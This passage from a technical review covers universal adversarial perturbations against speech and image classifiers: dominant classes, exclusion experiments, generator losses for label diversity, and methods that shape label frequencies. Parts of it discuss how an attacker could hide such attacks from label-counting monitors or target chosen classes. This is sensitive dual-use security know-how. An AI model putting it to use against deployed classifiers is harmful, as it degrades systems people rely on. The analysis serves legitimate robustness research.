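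Vadillo and colleagues call "left" and "unknown" dominant in nine runs, judging by the shares of fooled recordings. Only five perturbations meet their stricter formal threshold for p_j, all with "left" as the leading class. Perturbations 7 and 8 miss it by less than half a percentage point, and 2, 4 and 6 fall well short. For example, 91% of perturbation 8's errors are "unknown", but it misses the threshold because it fools only about a third of the recordings. It would probably pass the test that counts attracted classes, since it fools at least 35% of the recordings in each of seven classes and nearly all of those fooled become "unknown". The number of runs with a dominant class therefore depends on the definition, although the errors are clearly concentrated in all ten.

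The five perturbations that sent at least 87% of their errors to "left" fooled 41.8% of recordings on average, compared with 34.1% for the other five. This is only suggestive with so few runs, but one possible explanation is that recordings are easier to push into "left" than into "unknown" or "up".

Recordings that already belong to the dominant class almost never change their label. For the five perturbations that favoured "left" most strongly, the fooling rate on recordings of "left" was 0% after rounding. It was 4% for perturbation 4, which sent a smaller majority of its errors to "left". The rate was 0% for perturbation 7 on recordings of "up" and 1% for perturbation 8 on "unknown". Vadillo and colleagues explain that the perturbation makes the model more confident in the dominant class, which is the correct label for these recordings. "Unknown" recordings are not resistant to perturbations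 in general, since the five that favoured "left" most strongly fooled between 37% and 52% of them.

A dominant class limits the fooling rate. A perturbation that sent every recording to one of 12 equally common classes would still leave a twelfth of them unfooled, because they were already assigned to it. In the speech experiment, the mean fooling rate was 37.9% over all recordings and 41.7% with the dominant classes excluded. Also excluding "silence", which was hard to fool in every run, raises it to 45.0%. On ImageNet, a single dominant label would leave about one image in a thousand unfooled for this reason.

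These numbers are the same in the first preprint and the later version of the paper, which adds significance tests only for other experiments. The ten runs all attack one trained network, so they show that the search keeps returning to the same few classes in that network. A second network trained on the same recordings might have different dominant classes.

### Text, medical images and newer models

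Vadillo and colleagues cite earlier reports of dominant classes in two other settings, one of which is text. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for a sequence of words that fools a classifier when added to any input. Adding a single word at the beginning could lower accuracy from 93% to 50%. Words can't be changed slightly, so the natural limit on these perturbations is the number of words, and readers can easily see them.

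The other setting is medical diagnosis. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) attacked models with seven architectures on three tasks: classifying skin lesions, detecting diabetic eye disease that needs a referral, and detecting pneumonia. They found the models vulnerable to both untargeted and targeted universal perturbations.

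The definitions of dominance don't work for tasks with only two classes, such as detecting pneumonia. Each input has only one wrong class, so 1/(K − 1) equals 1 and no threshold can exceed it. It is still worth measuring whether the perturbation changes predictions in both directions or pushes them all toward the same class.

Even the simplest model pushes everything the same way. Suppose a linear classifier answers "pneumonia" when g(x) = w·x + c is positive. Adding v gives

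g(x + v) = g(x) + w·v.

Adding v changes the score of every image by the same amount, w·v. If this change is positive, some healthy patients' images become "pneumonia", but no image changes from "pneumonia" to healthy. One-sided errors in a two-class task are therefore weaker evidence of a special class than the speech results, where one or two of the 11 available wrong labels accounted for nearly all the errors. One-sided errors also limit how far accuracy can fall. If the two classes are equally common, a model that gives every input the same label is still 50% accurate.

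For newer image models, there is less evidence about dominant classes than about fooling rates. *FG-UAP* tested three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers. Its perturbations fooled the smallest, middle and largest models on 92.5%, 83.5% and 85.6% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 96.4% for the convolutional network ResNet-50. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) extends universal attacks to vision models that learn their features without labels. These results don't show whether the newer models share the pattern, because a fooling rate can be high whether the fooled images receive one dominant label or hundreds of minor ones. The detailed evidence comes from GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and from the small speech model.

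### Why attacks on single images look different

Ozbulak and colleagues found that perturbations tailored to one image often lead to a label that was already plausible for that image. They started with 19,025 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks, including two vision transformers, classified correctly. Each attack targeted a selected wrong class on one network. Among the altered images that then fooled another network, 71% received a label from the original image's top five. The correct label takes first place, so a wrong label picked at random would be one of the other four only 0.4% of the time.

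The new labels also tended to fall in the same broad category as the original ones. Of the adversarial pictures made from dogs, 84.6% were classified as another breed. ImageNet has 130 dog classes, so random wrong labels would have been dog breeds about 13% of the time. For birds the figure was 71.4%, against about 6% by chance. The tendency was weaker for many manufactured objects. For example, only 12.6% of the pictures of electronic equipment were classified as something else in that category.

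Such errors need not be concentrated in a few classes. If a terrier is mislabelled as another breed of terrier and a lorry as another kind of lorry, each new label is among the original top five for its picture, but no label receives more than a small share of the total. Under a universal perturbation, the terrier and the lorry may get the same label, even if it was unlikely for both. An attack on one picture can use whichever class boundary is closest to it, but a universal perturbation has to use a single direction for all pictures. A class that is fairly close to most pictures can therefore be a better target than one that is very close to only a few.

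The top-five result is still an imperfect comparison, because the number of pictures per perturbation is not the only difference. Ozbulak and colleagues counted labels on networks other than the one used to compute the attack. A perturbation that only partly works on another network may leave a picture near its original class, which would favour plausible labels. One of their two attacks also allowed changes of up to 38 brightness levels per pixel, nearly four times the usual limit for universal perturbations. A cleaner test would compare the labels from DeepFool's separate perturbations with those from a universal one, using the same network and pictures.

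The two patterns can also occur together. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) redrew the label graph for VOC2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, and weighted each arrow by the number of images whose label changed in that direction. A layout program that places strongly linked labels close together, without using their meanings, put labels from the same category side by side. Cats and dogs, for example, were closely linked. A few dominant labels still drew images from across the categories, so under that perturbation an image's new label depended only partly on what the image showed.

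## Excluding the dominant class from the search

The unrestricted search nearly always found perturbations that steered the speech model towards "left" or "unknown". To test whether the attack depended on those two classes, Vadillo and colleagues repeated the search, first with "left" forbidden and then with both forbidden. The new perturbations fooled the model somewhat less often, and most of the errors they caused still went to a single class, usually "unknown" when only "left" was forbidden and "up" when both were.

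### The restricted algorithm

The restricted search adds a list R of excluded classes. It starts with v = 0 and a fooling rate of zero. In each pass it shuffles the recordings and does the following for each recording x:

1. If x + v already has a different label from x, move on to the next recording.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v, considering only the boundaries of classes that are not in R. Call the resulting step Δv.
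3. Add Δv to v and project the sum back into the budget. Call the result v′.
4. Compute the fooling rate of v′ on the whole search set.
5. Replace v with v′ only if this rate is higher than the current one and the label of x + v + Δv is not in R.

With an empty list, this is the search from the unrestricted runs, so the list is the only planned difference between the experiments.

In step 2, DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary of a permitted class, which is at least as far away as the nearest boundary overall. The model doesn't change, so the region of "left" stays where it was. Because DeepFool stops at any change of label, a path towards a permitted class can enter an excluded region and end there. The second condition in step 5 then discards the step.

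Recordings from an excluded class stay in the search. If "left" is excluded, DeepFool still tries to push recordings of "left" into another class.

The first condition in step 5 comes from the unrestricted speech search and has nothing to do with exclusion. It requires a lot of computation because the search has to classify all 1,200 recordings for each trial perturbation, or up to 1.44 million classifications per pass. It also prevents the search from taking a step that helps only in combination with a later one.

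### The toy search without class B

The toy classifier's scores are A = 0, B = 2·x1 − 1 and C = x2 − 1. With B excluded, DeepFool can only move the three inputs toward C, whose boundary is 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 away from them. The table shows one pass with the earlier budget of 0.61 and one with a budget of 1.1, again with DeepFool's steps lengthened by 2%.

| Budget | Input | DeepFool step | Trial v′ | Inputs fooled by v′ | Kept? |
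|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | (0, 0) | (0, 1.02) | (0, 0.61) | 0 of 3 | no |
| 0.61 | (−0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0.816) | (0, 0.61) | 0 of 3 | no |
| 0.61 | (0.1, −0.2) | (0, 1.224) | (0, 0.61) | 0 of 3 | no |
| 1.1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1.02) | (0, 1.02) | 2 of 3 | yes |
| 1.1 | (−0.1, 0.2) | already in C | – | – | – |
| 1.1 | (0.1, −0.2) | (0, 0.184) | (0, 1.1) | 2 of 3 | no |

With the smaller budget, the search fools no input and returns v = 0. The vector (0.61, 0) still fits the budget and would move all three inputs into B, but the search cannot reach it. With the larger budget, C becomes the dominant class and receives two of the three inputs. Moving the third input into C as well takes a vector of length just over 1.2, twice the length needed for B.

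The order of the inputs also matters. If the search with a budget of 1.1 starts at (0.1, −0.2), DeepFool's step moves that input to (0.1, 1.024). This point is in C, so the step passes the second condition. The projection then shortens v to (0, 1.1), which moves the input only to (0.1, 0.9), still in A. The search keeps the shortened step anyway because it fools the other two inputs.

### Why excluded classes still receive inputs

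In this toy classifier, a step towards C never raises B's score, but real classes are rarely so independent. Suppose instead that C's score is 0.5·x1 + x2 − 1. A step towards C then moves the input right as well as up, and moving right also raises B's score.

Suppose the budget is ample and there are only two inputs, (0, 0) and (0.2, −0.2), both labelled A. From (0, 0), DeepFool moves towards C and returns the step (0.408, 0.816), which puts the input just inside C. The same step moves the second input to (0.608, 0.616), where B scores 0.216 and C scores −0.08, so the second input gets the excluded label, B. The search keeps the step because both labels have changed and it checks only the first input's new label, which is C.

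The check would work for an input at (0.45, 0). Its step towards C leads to about (0.77, 0.63), where the label is B, so the search discards the step. But step 5 applies this check only to the input that produced the step, and only before the projection. The fooling rate in step 4 counts every changed label, including changes to excluded classes. Later steps can also move earlier inputs into an excluded region, and the search does not control which region new recordings will be moved into.

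Exclusion therefore restricts the steps the search may take, but the model can still give any label. A stricter version could count only changes to permitted classes as successes in step 4. Vadillo and colleagues did not do this, so the share of errors that still went to "left" shows how often the model picks that class when no step targets it.

### What happened to the speech model

Vadillo and colleagues ran the search ten times with "left" excluded and ten times with both "left" and "unknown" excluded. They used the same budget, number of passes and search set size as before. The table gives each perturbation's fooling rate on test recordings that the model labelled correctly before the perturbation was added, followed by the most common wrong label and its share of the errors.

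| Run | No exclusion | "Left" excluded | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3%, left (91%) | 37.7%, unknown (94%) | 33.9%, up (88%) |
| 2 | 35.3%, unknown (50%) | 31.6%, unknown (69%) | 34.2%, up (83%) |
| 3 | 41.3%, left (87%) | 36.4%, unknown (91%) | 37.5%, up (85%) |
| 4 | 38.5%, left (59%) | 37.4%, unknown (95%) | 34.9%, right (79%) |
| 5 | 38.4%, left (90%) | 32.9%, unknown (85%) | 34.3%, up (88%) |
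| 6 | 30.1%, unknown (78%) | 30.3%, unknown (89%) | 29.8%, right (77%) |
| 7 | 32.5%, up (92%) | 34.6%, unknown (92%) | 32.9%, go (95%) |
| 8 | 34.0%, unknown (91%) | 34.3%, unknown (93%) | 30.9%, up (89%) |
| 9 | 41.1%, left (93%) | 37.1%, unknown (97%) | 33.9%, up (91%) |
| 10 | 41.9%, left (94%) | 36.8%, up (88%) | 35.2%, up (88%) |
| Mean fooling rate | 37.94% | 34.90% | 33.75% |

When "left" was excluded, the leading class was "unknown" in nine runs and "up" in the tenth. When both "left" and "unknown" were excluded, it was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. Neither "right" nor "go" had received more than 2% of the errors caused by the unrestricted perturbations.

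Excluding dominant classes did not spread the errors more evenly across the other classes. The leading class received 83% of the errors on average without exclusion, 89% with "left" excluded and 86% with both "left" and "unknown" excluded. The first figure is lowest mainly because "left" and "unknown" split the errors in two of the unrestricted runs, and excluding "left" ended the split. The formal threshold for dominance is a third of all recordings from other classes. By that measure, five perturbations had a dominant class without exclusion, and seven had one with "left" excluded. With both classes excluded, four had one, and a fifth perturbation is too close to the threshold to classify from rounded figures.

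"Left" also remained among the errors. It received 7% of them on average in both sets of restricted runs, and up to 20% in a single run. The average is slightly below the 9% it would get if errors were spread evenly over the 11 wrong classes, but "left" was still the second most common wrong label in most runs, including all seven that led to "up" with both classes excluded. Directions that push recordings towards "unknown" or "up" seem to push some towards "left" as well, as in the modified toy classifier.

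### Whether the drop is more than chance

The mean fooling rate fell by 3.0 points when "left" was excluded and by 4.2 points when both classes were. The best run's rate fell more, from 46.34% without exclusion to 37.73% with "left" excluded and 37.49% with both excluded. But rates also varied between runs with the same settings. The standard deviation was 5.0 points without exclusion, 2.6 with "left" excluded and 2.2 with both excluded, so both drops in the mean are smaller than the typical difference between two unrestricted runs.

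An average over ten runs varies less than a single run. If the runs in different sets are independent, the first drop has a standard error of 1.8 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that drop about 11% of the time. For the drop with both classes excluded, the probability is about 3%.

Vadillo and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs runs that have the same number and ranks the differences between them by size. Both drops are significant at the 5% level, but the difference of about one point between the two restricted sets is not. Pairing makes sense only if the paired runs share something, such as the same search recordings or the same shuffling. Vadillo and colleagues do not describe such a link, but one seems likely, because the rates without exclusion and with "left" excluded have a correlation of 0.79 across the ten pairs, which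 would be unlikely for unrelated runs. The first drop is therefore probably real, though modest.

The individual pairs suggest that the difference comes from the runs in which "left" received many of the errors. In seven of the unrestricted runs, "left" received at least 45% of the errors, and the rate fell in all seven when "left" was excluded, by 4.7 points on average. In the other three (runs 6, 7 and 8), "left" had received at most 17% of the errors, and the rate rose slightly. Exclusion lowered the highest rates but hardly changed the lowest, which stayed at about 30% in all three sets.

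Vadillo and colleagues cautiously infer that some classes are more dominant than others. Another possible explanation is that excluding any class slows the search, because it makes DeepFool take longer steps and discards some of them, so the search might make less progress in five passes. The three unrestricted runs that made little use of "left" are evidence against this, because they averaged 32.2%, slightly less than the runs with "left" excluded. This suggests that the direction towards "left" really is better than the alternatives. A direct test would be to exclude a class that is never dominant, such as "yes", and see whether the fooling rate still falls, but Vadillo and colleagues did not do this.

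The experiments stopped at two excluded classes. The fooling rate was still 33.75% at that point, and nobody knows how many more classes could have been excluded before the attack collapsed. The runs establish that this network has several directions that each fool it on about a third of the recordings and lead to different classes. All thirty perturbations attack one trained network, on one dataset, with one budget and one type of search, so the runs cannot establish how common this is.

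### What a dominant class costs the attacker

At the end of their paper, Vadillo and colleagues suggest that preventing dominant classes could make attacks stronger, because a perturbation does not fool the model on recordings that already belong to its dominant class. In their own experiment, however, the fooling rate fell. A short calculation, not in their paper, helps explain why there was so little to gain.

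With K equally common classes, a perturbation that gives every input the same label has a fooling rate of 1 − 1/K. This is 91.7% with 12 classes, a loss of 8.3 points, and 99.9% with 1,000 classes, a loss of 0.1 points. These losses are upper limits. Suppose a share s of inputs start in the dominant class and the fooling rate on all other inputs is r. If the perturbation never fools the dominant class, its overall rate is (1 − s)·r, compared with r if it fooled that class as often as the rest. The loss is therefore s·r, which cannot exceed s.

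For the best unrestricted speech perturbation, "left" makes up 8.8% of the correctly labelled recordings and r is 50.8%, so the loss is 4.5 points. The average loss over the ten runs is 3.7 points. To recover those points, an attacker would have to fool the protected recordings while still fooling at least as many of the others. With exclusion, the rate outside the dominant classes fell from 41.68% to 37.39% and then to 37.08%, which outweighed any gain on the protected recordings.

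Excluding the dominant class did not remove the protection either, because each new dominant class protected its own recordings. The next table gives the average fooling rate over ten runs for recordings of three classes.

| Recordings of | No exclusion | "Left" excluded | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| "unknown" | 32% | 6% | 42% |
| "up" | 38% | 32% | 13% |

In the first restricted set, the attacker fooled more recordings of "left" but fewer of "unknown". In the second, it fooled more recordings of "unknown" but far fewer of "up". The fooling rate on recordings of "yes" also fell, from 45% to 31% in both restricted sets, probably because these recordings are easier to push into "left" than into the classes that replaced it.

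Exclusion is also unlikely to help much in general, because every perturbation the restricted search can return is also allowed in the unrestricted search. A perfect unrestricted search would therefore do at least as well. Exclusion can raise the fooling rate only when it happens to steer an imperfect search away from a poor result. This may explain the small increases in runs 6, 7 and 8, which average less than one point.

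A dominant class can seriously reduce the fooling rate when there are few classes or when one of them is very common. If 60% of the scans in a medical test set are healthy and a perturbation turns every prediction into "healthy", it fools at most 40% of them. The attacker would do better with a perturbation that pushes towards a rarer class. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the reduction is negligible. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* reports a perturbation that fools VGG-16 on 97.4% of images, although the model classifies 90.1% of all perturbed images as "brain coral". *FG-UAP* reports a fooling rate of 98.45% on the same architecture, with 93.32% of perturbed images assigned to one class.

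About 1,300 of the 50,000 test images kept their label under the first of these perturbations. The test set has 50 images of brain coral, so even if all of them kept their label, they would make up only about 4% of the images that the attack missed. Most of the rest seem to resist because of something in the images themselves. Two of the perturbations that the same researchers computed for VGG-16 missed 1,282 and 1,307 images, with 1,028 in common. Random misses would have overlapped on about 34. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges or repetitive patterns. An attacker who wants a higher fooling rate on ImageNet would gain more from studying these images than from avoiding the dominant class.

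### Other dominant classes in image models

No one appears to have published a replication of the exclusion experiment on image classifiers, or a later attack that uses the same restriction. However, image researchers have obtained other dominant classes by different methods, and their results are consistent with those of the speech runs.

One way to change the dominant class is to change the training images. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) looked for a perturbation v that makes the network's output for x + v as similar as possible to its output for v alone, whatever the image x. For VGG-16, a search on ImageNet photographs produced a perturbation that turned 84% of test images into "sock", while a search on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, produced one that turned 85% into "church". DenseNet-121 likewise switched from "carton" to "theater curtain".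 But VGG-19 and ResNet-152 kept their dominant classes ("common iguana" and "theater curtain") with both collections, and repeated runs on one collection gave a stable result. The choice of images may affect the dominant class only when two or more directions work about equally well for a network.

*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* describes a more extreme version, in which the search used images from only one class. The resulting perturbations were almost as effective as those found with images from all classes, and repeated runs mostly led to the same dominant label. Searching with images from a different class led to a different dominant label.

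The search objective also affects which class becomes dominant. *FG-UAP* uses ImageNet photographs and a pretrained VGG-16 from the same software library that Ye and colleagues used, but its search pushes the network's internal features for x + v away from those for x. The resulting dominant class is "brain coral", whereas Ye and colleagues found "sock". VGG-16 therefore has at least three possible dominant classes, each of which can receive more than four fifths of all images.

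*FG-UAP* also comes closest to measuring how much the fooling rate drops when the search gives up the dominant class, "brain coral". Its search can target a chosen label, and targeting "brain coral" gave a fooling rate of 98.1%. For ten other classes picked at random, the rates were between 93.0% and 95.8%, with an average of 94.6%. The drop of 3.5 points is close to the losses in the speech experiment. However, targeting another class does not exclude "brain coral". In those ten tests, between 12% and 22% of the images received a new label other than the target, and some of those labels may still have been "brain coral".

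Several other methods also restrict labels, but in different ways. The perturbation in *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) fools a network on inputs from a chosen group of classes and has limited influence on the rest, which could help an attacker stay unnoticed. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) restricts the new label instead, but for attacks on single images. It sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 broad groups and bars the attack from choosing a label in the original image's group, so an image of a terrier cannot be relabelled as another breed of dog. The forbidden labels therefore depend on the image, whereas Vadillo and colleagues use one list for every recording.

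*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020), which also works with speech commands, goes furthest in controlling the outcome. It sets in advance how often each wrong label should appear, then uses targeted attacks on individual recordings to produce that mix. One motive is concealment, since different attacks tend to produce similar distributions of labels, which a defender could learn to recognise. Universal perturbations could be detected in the same way. A monitor that counts predictions would soon flag a speech system that labels nearly half of all recordings "left", and excluding "left" would only replace that signal with a surplus of "unknown".

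## Spreading the errors over many classes

When Vadillo and colleagues excluded the class "left", the speech model's errors gathered in another class instead of spreading out. An attacker who wants errors in more classes, or wants to choose which classes they fall in, needs a different method.

### A generator with a diversity loss

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a neural network, called the generator, to turn random numbers into universal perturbations. The generator takes ten random numbers between −1 and 1 and produces a perturbation the size of an image, with every value between −10 and 10. Once trained, it produces a new perturbation almost instantly from each new set of random numbers, whereas the 2016 algorithm has to run a new search each time.

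Two losses guide the training. The fooling loss is

L_f = −log(1 − q′_c),

where c is the classifier's label for the clean image and q′_c is the softmax probability of that label after the perturbation is added. The loss is 2.3 when q′_c is 0.9 and only 0.01 when q′_c is 0.01, so images that the perturbation already fools have little influence on the training.

With this loss alone, the generator could ignore the random numbers and produce the same effective perturbation every time. The diversity loss discourages that:

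L_d = −Σₙ d( f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δ′ₙ) ).

f is the classifier's softmax output, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two outputs are identical and 1 when the classifier is certain of a different label each time. Each training step takes 32 or 64 images and the same number of perturbations. It adds one perturbation to each image, then shuffles the perturbations so that every image gets a different one, and compares the two outputs for each image. The generator minimises L_f + λL_d, where λ, normally 1, is the weight on diversity.

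To see how widely the labels spread, Mopuri and colleagues added ten of the generator's perturbations to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the ten label distributions. On the network VGG-F, 257 labels covered 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the 2016 algorithm. The fooling rates were almost the same, at 94.1% and 93.7%. The most common labels were "jigsaw puzzle", "maypole", "otter", "dome" and "electric fan". The labels were still far from evenly spread, since it would take 950 labels to cover 95% of the predictions if all 1,000 were equally common.

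More diversity comes at a price, as three generators for ResNet-50 show.

| Diversity weight λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 62 labels and lowers the fooling rate by 2.4 points. Going from 1 to 10 adds only 33 more labels and lowers the fooling rate by another 10.4 points.

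### Diverse perturbations and diverse labels

The diversity loss compares the effects of two perturbations on the same image. Dominant classes depend on the labels that different images receive under the same perturbation, which the loss does not compare.

Suppose a generator for the toy classifier produces two perturbations, one that moves every input deep into B and one that moves every input deep into C. Whenever a training step compares the two, the cosine distance is close to 1, so the diversity loss is nearly as low as it can be, even though each perturbation sends every input to a single dominant class. Now suppose the generator always produces the same perturbation, which moves half of the inputs into B and half into C. The labels under that perturbation are more varied, but this variety does not lower the diversity loss.

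The label count mixes these two kinds of diversity because it averages over ten perturbations. If each perturbation needed only 30 labels to cover 95% of its predictions, and no two shared any of those labels, covering 95% of the averaged predictions could take as many as 300. The figure of 257 therefore doesn't measure how many labels a typical single perturbation produces. Mopuri and colleagues also don't say whether the 173 labels for the 2016 algorithm come from one perturbation or several.

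Another problem is that the count includes images that keep their original label. Suppose every fooled image got the same label and the remaining images were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. Covering 95% of the predictions would then take about 540 labels at a fooling rate of 89% and about 790 at 76%, although the errors are as concentrated as possible in both cases. The real counts are lower, so the images that keep their label must be concentrated in certain classes. Still, some of the rise from 253 to 348 labels probably comes from the lower fooling rate. This matters less for the comparison on VGG-F, where the two fooling rates are close.

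Mopuri and colleagues attribute the increase from 173 to 257 labels to the diversity loss, but their generator differs from the 2016 algorithm in many other ways. A fairer test would include a generator trained without that loss and would count only the fooled images, one perturbation at a time.

They introduced it because repeated runs of earlier searches seemed to find nearly the same perturbation. However, the five GoogLeNet perturbations from 2016 are almost perpendicular, even though they look similar. *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on single-image attacks, measures the variety of candidate directions by the average cosine similarity between pairs. It also cautions that pursuing variety indiscriminately can discard useful information about which directions lead to the target class.

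A loss that rewards varied labels under one perturbation is easy to write down. Let p̄ⱼ be the average softmax probability of class j over a batch of images with the same perturbation. The entropy

H = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ

is 0 if the classifier is certain that every image belongs to the same class, and log 2 if it is certain of B for half of them and C for the other half. Because the generator minimises its loss, subtracting a multiple of H from the fooling loss would reward varied labels and address dominant classes directly. *NAG* does not do this, and how much fooling rate it would cost is unknown.

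### Later generators, and a filter without a diversity loss

A second generator needs no training images. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) replaces them with "class impressions", synthetic images that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. The method starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise that class's score. It uses the score before softmax because the softmax probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall, which tends to give poor images. Small random rotations, crops and changes of scale make the impressions more robust. The process stops at a randomly chosen confidence between 55% and 99%, so that some impressions are harder to classify than others.

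The training set contains ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the fooling and diversity losses are like those of *NAG*. On VGG-F, 212 labels covered 95% of the predictions. This figure is also an average over ten perturbations, so the same doubts apply to it. The average fooling rate on six networks was about 76%, compared with 57% for an earlier search without data and 85% for the 2016 algorithm. The rate was close to the 2016 algorithm's on VGG-F (92% against 94%) but much lower on ResNet-152 (61% against 84%).

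Both generators attack networks that are now old. Recent work, such as the 2025 search by Zhang and colleagues, has mostly focused on higher fooling rates and better transfer. Some newer generators take a target class as an input, so the attacker can choose the label. According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), existing generators of this kind overfit to the target classes used in training.

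An experiment by Warnecke and Rieck (2026) in *Almost for Free* gives an idea of what happens without any diversity loss. They train a small image filter to fool a classifier. The filter is the same for every image, but the perturbation it produces differs from one image to the next. Even so, with a 5 × 5 filter, ResNet-50 labelled 39.1% of the images that fooled it as "window screen", while the next most common label received only 1.6%. With a filter that made changes about three times as large, the most common labels were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). The two filters shared none of their five most common labels.

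Errors can therefore concentrate in one class even when images do not all receive the same perturbation. The larger changes also spread the labels more widely, even though the loss does not reward variety. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that the filter has more freedom when larger changes are allowed. But with only one filter of each strength, the difference could be partly due to chance.

### Choosing how often each label appears

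In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano set the label frequencies in advance and attack each recording separately, using a random draw to choose the target class.

A transition matrix T sets the odds of each draw. Its entry tᵢⱼ is the probability of sending an input from class i to class j. If pᵢ is the share of inputs in class i and p̃ⱼ is the share of predictions that the attacker wants for class j, the matrix must satisfy

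- Σᵢ pᵢtᵢⱼ = p̃ⱼ for every class j, and
- Σⱼ tᵢⱼ = 1 for every class i, with no negative entries.

The attacker wants the matrix with the smallest Σᵢ tᵢᵢ that satisfies these conditions, because tᵢᵢ is the probability that an input of class i keeps its label. The objective and the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

Some target distributions make it impossible to fool every input. Suppose there are three equally common classes and the attacker wants 80% of predictions to be A. Inputs from the other two classes can make up at most 66.7% of all predictions, so at least 13.3% must come from A inputs that keep their label. That is 40% of the A inputs, so t_AA must be at least 0.4.

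The perturbation budget makes things harder, because a given recording may be unable to reach some classes. The attack tries to reach each class in turn, drops those it cannot reach, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If T assigns 0.6 to B and 0.4 to C but a recording can only reach C, it always goes to C. Many such cases would push the actual label frequencies away from the planned ones. The paper compares four ways of choosing T:

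1. Method 1 uses only the original and desired label frequencies. It also favours small minimum values for the transitions between different classes, so that few of them are zero.
2. Method 2 estimates from sample recordings what share of each class can reach each other class, and penalises entries of T that exceed that share.
3. Method 3 starts with a matrix built from the observed numbers of reachable transitions and multiplies its entries by factors, keeping the largest factor small.
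4. Method 4 sets separate probabilities for every combination of classes that a recording might be able to reach. With 12 classes, this can take about 590,000 variables, compared with a few hundred for the other methods.

The main experiment used the 12 speech classes, a targeted version of DeepFool and 100 randomly drawn target distributions. Each of 50 random divisions of the data provided 500 recordings per class to compute T and another 500 to test it. The table gives average fooling rates, and its last column gives the highest rate the underlying attack could reach.

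| ℓ2 budget | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.2% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.01 | 62.4% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 85.2% | 92.3% | 92.5% |

Method 3 matched the target distributions best but fooled the model on fewer recordings, and method 1 matched them worst. With budgets of 0.05 or more, a class's share under methods 2, 3 and 4 differed from its target by about three percentage points on average, and the largest difference for any class was below nine points. The average class makes up 8.3% of the predictions, so an error of several points could still be noticeable.

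The most useful target for concealing an attack is the distribution of labels that the model produces on clean recordings, because a monitor that only counted labels would then have little evidence of the attack. All four methods came close to this distribution. This is easy with a tiny budget, because most recordings keep their label, but the match remained close with larger budgets that fooled the model on almost every recording.

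The results were similar with three other attacks. The four methods for choosing T performed most alike with attacks that could reach many classes from each starting class. With an attack that takes a single gradient step, few transitions were possible, and the choice of method mattered more.

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, universal perturbations fooled the speech model on only about 38% of the recordings. The higher rates here depend on computing targeted attacks for each recording. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano propose a universal version as future work, but it could not use random draws in the same way, because adding one fixed vector to the same input always produces the same label. The vector would have to push different recordings across different decision boundaries to produce the desired mix of labels.

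Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, also try to keep label frequencies from revealing an attack. They attack models that keep adjusting to the inputs they receive. Earlier attacks on such models made the target label conspicuously common. Theirs redirects only inputs that carry a chosen trigger, and a second loss penalises changes to the model's other predictions. The two goals conflicted in 99.9% of the training steps.

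### Choosing which classes to fool

A universal perturbation can also be made to target only some classes. Computing it from images of those classes alone can still lower accuracy on the others. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang and colleagues tried this with five classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95.

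To protect the other classes, the search needs to include their images and give them a loss of their own. For an image of a chosen class with original label c, the loss is

max( f_c(x + v) − max_{j≠c} fⱼ(x + v), 0 ).

This loss is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Once the label changes, the loss is 0, and pushing the image further does not reduce it. For images of the other classes, the loss is the cross-entropy for the original label. The search minimises the sum of both losses.

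How often the search sees each kind of image matters a great deal, as the results for the same five classes show.

| Images used in the search | Accuracy lost on the five chosen classes | Accuracy lost on the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen classes only | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |
| All classes in their natural proportions | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Half chosen, half other | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |

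Groups of similar classes are easier to attack than mixed ones. With VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 63.8 points for five classes of furniture and 38.6 points for five classes of insects. A single perturbation for both groups lowered accuracy by 41.3 points, well below the 51.2-point average of the two separate results. On ImageNet, the most selective perturbation lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 78.7 points on aircraft and 16.1 points on everything else. But on VGG-16, a perturbation aimed at "space objects" lowered accuracy by 20.0 points on those classes and 18.5 points on the rest. Each ImageNet group has only about 150 test images, so these figures are rough.

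These perturbations control which inputs get a new label but not which label they get. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy, which would be the same whether the model labelled all the misclassified aircraft images "window screen" or spread them over hundreds of labels.

### Sending one class to a chosen label

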